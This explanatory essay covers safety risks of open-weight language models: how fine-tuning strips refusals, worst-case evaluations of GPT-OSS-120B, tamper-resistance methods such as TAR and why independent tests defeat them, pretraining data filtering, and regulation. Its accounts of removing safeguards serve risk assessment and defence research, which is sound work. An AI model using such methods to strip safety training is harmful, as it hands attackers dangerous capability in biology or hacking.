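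Refusal rates measured at release are therefore a poor guide to how the copies people go on to use will behave. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models as agents, which can use software tools as well as write replies. It gave them 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. According to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, the models complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These figures are useful to a company that plans to run one of the models unmodified. But *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models whose refusals had been removed would carry out many harmful tasks as agents and kept most of their general abilities.

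### Testing for the worst case

Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and didn't release any of the results.

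The training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing general ability. The released model had scored 0% on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. A model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.

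In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model's gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints. The original model refused none of these tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools.

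OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results affected the release. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

### What a model can do and what it will do

A refusal test asks what a model will do, while worst-case testing asks what it can do. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose we send dangerous questions to two models:

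| | Questions answered | Correct when it answers | Correct dangerous answers, as released | Correct dangerous answers, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 80% |
| Model B | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Model A looks safer at release, but a modified copy of it is eight times as useful to an attacker as a modified copy of model B. Public safety rankings mostly measure how safe a model is at release (the first column). For example, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know how useful a modified copy would be to an attacker (the last column).

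Worst-case testing can underestimate what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better data or software might have drawn more out of GPT-OSS-120B, so their results are closer to a lower bound than a true worst case. An attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better tools. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, which probably makes those models look less capable than they could be. This strengthens the case that GPT-OSS-120B added little to the existing risk.

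Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in that argument about added risk. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much risk. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit on capability.

Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open model families of 2025, each from a different organization, and found that only OpenAI reported testing its model after hostile fine-tuning. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

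### Training a model to resist tampering

One proposed safeguard is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. They first suppress the model's dangerous knowledge in an ordinary way, then repeat three steps:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model briefly on dangerous material.
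2. Measure how well the attack worked.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well.

The quantity they minimize is roughly

total loss = λ₁ × (success of the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

where the two λs (lambdas) set how much each part counts. Without the second part, training could make the model resistant by making it useless.

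They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would give 25%. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking but are not dangerous in themselves.

| Subject | No defense | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Accuracy on unrelated subjects, no defense → TAR |
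|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The four rival methods scored 61% to 66% on biosecurity after the attacks, so TAR was a large improvement. But an average can overstate how well a defense works, because an attacker needs only one successful attack. If 22 attacks left the model at 29% and four restored it to 70%, the average would still be about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR held up less well against some attacks than others.

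TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal than at preventing the recovery of knowledge. After five kinds of hostile fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. One likely reason for the weak protection is that the refusal version of TAR leaves the harmful abilities in place and protects only the model's tendency to refuse.

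Independent tests have been less favorable. Hossain and colleagues attacked the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B, and the worst harm score they produced was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

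They also applied seven defenses, including TAR, to three models each, and none withstood full-strength attacks without seriously damaging the model's abilities. Some did better against a weaker attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defense called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Similarly, freezing layers protected refusal against a few harmful examples but not against 100. These methods may therefore be more useful against accidental damage than against someone determined to remove the safeguards.

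Casper and colleagues see the same gap across the field. Developers of these defenses often report that a model withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers test such models, the best withstand only around several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't provide information it never learned, whether or not it refuses. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology before pretraining, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version removed 8% to 9% of documents, with no measurable loss of ability in unrelated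 subjects.

An attacker might get around this by collecting the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues think the cost of good data could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. The fairly harmless set of documents and test questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000.

But the filtered models could still use information given to them. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they answered biology questions well, so a model with a search tool might recover some of what filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often read the passage without the model's help. They also tried a second defense, which disrupts the model's activations on dangerous topics. It blocked this use of supplied passages, but none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied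 passages.

Filtering also does little to protect refusal itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Some models pretrained without toxic text were easier to jailbreak. Many kinds of harm don't depend on a separate body of knowledge that could be removed. A model that can write a convincing email from a bank can write a phishing email, and knowledge of how to attack software overlaps heavily with knowledge of how to defend it.

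Later tests of filtering are mixed:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest, undoing their most thorough filter took 13 times as much training text as undoing a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien's team did, had an advantage of only 1.5 times.
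- *DETER* (2026) found that a filtered model of about one billion parameters could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one after training on only 0.1 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Training the model against medical text during pretraining raised this to 2.1 million tokens, which is still very little.
- *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) retested O'Brien's models and found that the measured advantage of filtering can vanish or even reverse.

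*DETER* and O'Brien's study measured different things, which may explain why the *DETER* result looks much worse than O'Brien's, whose models resisted about 300 million tokens. A model could quickly become better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. The retest is harder to dismiss because it used the same models. It defines resistance as the number of steps a particular attack needs to reach a particular error, so a model that resists one attack may not resist another.

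Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in GPT-OSS-120B's pretraining, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Even so, some developers of biology models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

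### How far behind are open models?

The risk from modified copies depends on how capable the best open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

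When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, society may have only a few months to prepare before people can download a model with a similar ability and remove its refusals. Software companies could use the closed model during that time to find and fix flaws in their products. Half a year is much less useful against biological threats, where preparation can mean developing vaccines or building better ways to detect outbreaks. But both estimates are averages over tests, so an open model could be further behind, or not behind at all, on a specific dangerous task.

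### Should developers publish the weights?

Open weights have made much of the research on refusal possible. Researchers could find refusal directions, swap activations between models and remove directions during training because they had full access to the models. A company could give outsiders similar access to a closed model, but it would decide who got access and what they could study. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available at the time.

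Open weights also have economic and political benefits. People can adapt an open model to their own needs at lower cost and keep using it if its developer changes its prices or policies. Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. The effect on competition between countries is more contested. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open weights, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap in AI capability with the United States.

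Critics of open release worry most about severe misuse and the permanence of any mistake. A commentary from CTC at West Point, a US counterterrorism research center, reports tests of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests related to terrorism. It describes its results as a lower bound because the tests sent each prompt only once and used no jailbreaks.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a new open model adds to what an attacker can already do with a search engine, a jailbroken closed model or an older open one. For phishing, it probably adds very little, since many available models already write good emails. For biological weapons, the first open model to give novices substantial help could add a great deal, and nobody could withdraw it. The case for release is therefore strong for most models and much weaker for one that comes close to giving such help in worst-case tests.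 How often the original model refuses should have almost no effect on the decision.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe giving a small group access first, watching for unexpected uses and improving the safeguards before the full release. This can reveal a problem while the developer can still act on it, but it doesn't make the final release more reversible. They found no reports of staged release for any of the ten model families they reviewed.

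### What the rules require

Official policy has mostly avoided restricting open weights. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties don't cover a hobbyist who publishes a modified model.

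The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they are capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of those more capable models to test them with methods realistic attackers could use, including fine-tuning. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-OSS-120B. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power that month to restrict a model's access to the EU market. Such a restriction would not disable copies people had already downloaded.

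Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 also cover people who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, these people take on a developer's legal duties for the model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. That threshold makes sense for a company that substantially extends a model's abilities, but it is a poor test for changes to safety training. O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, which puts it roughly 600 times below the threshold, and removing refusals usually takes far less training than that attack did.
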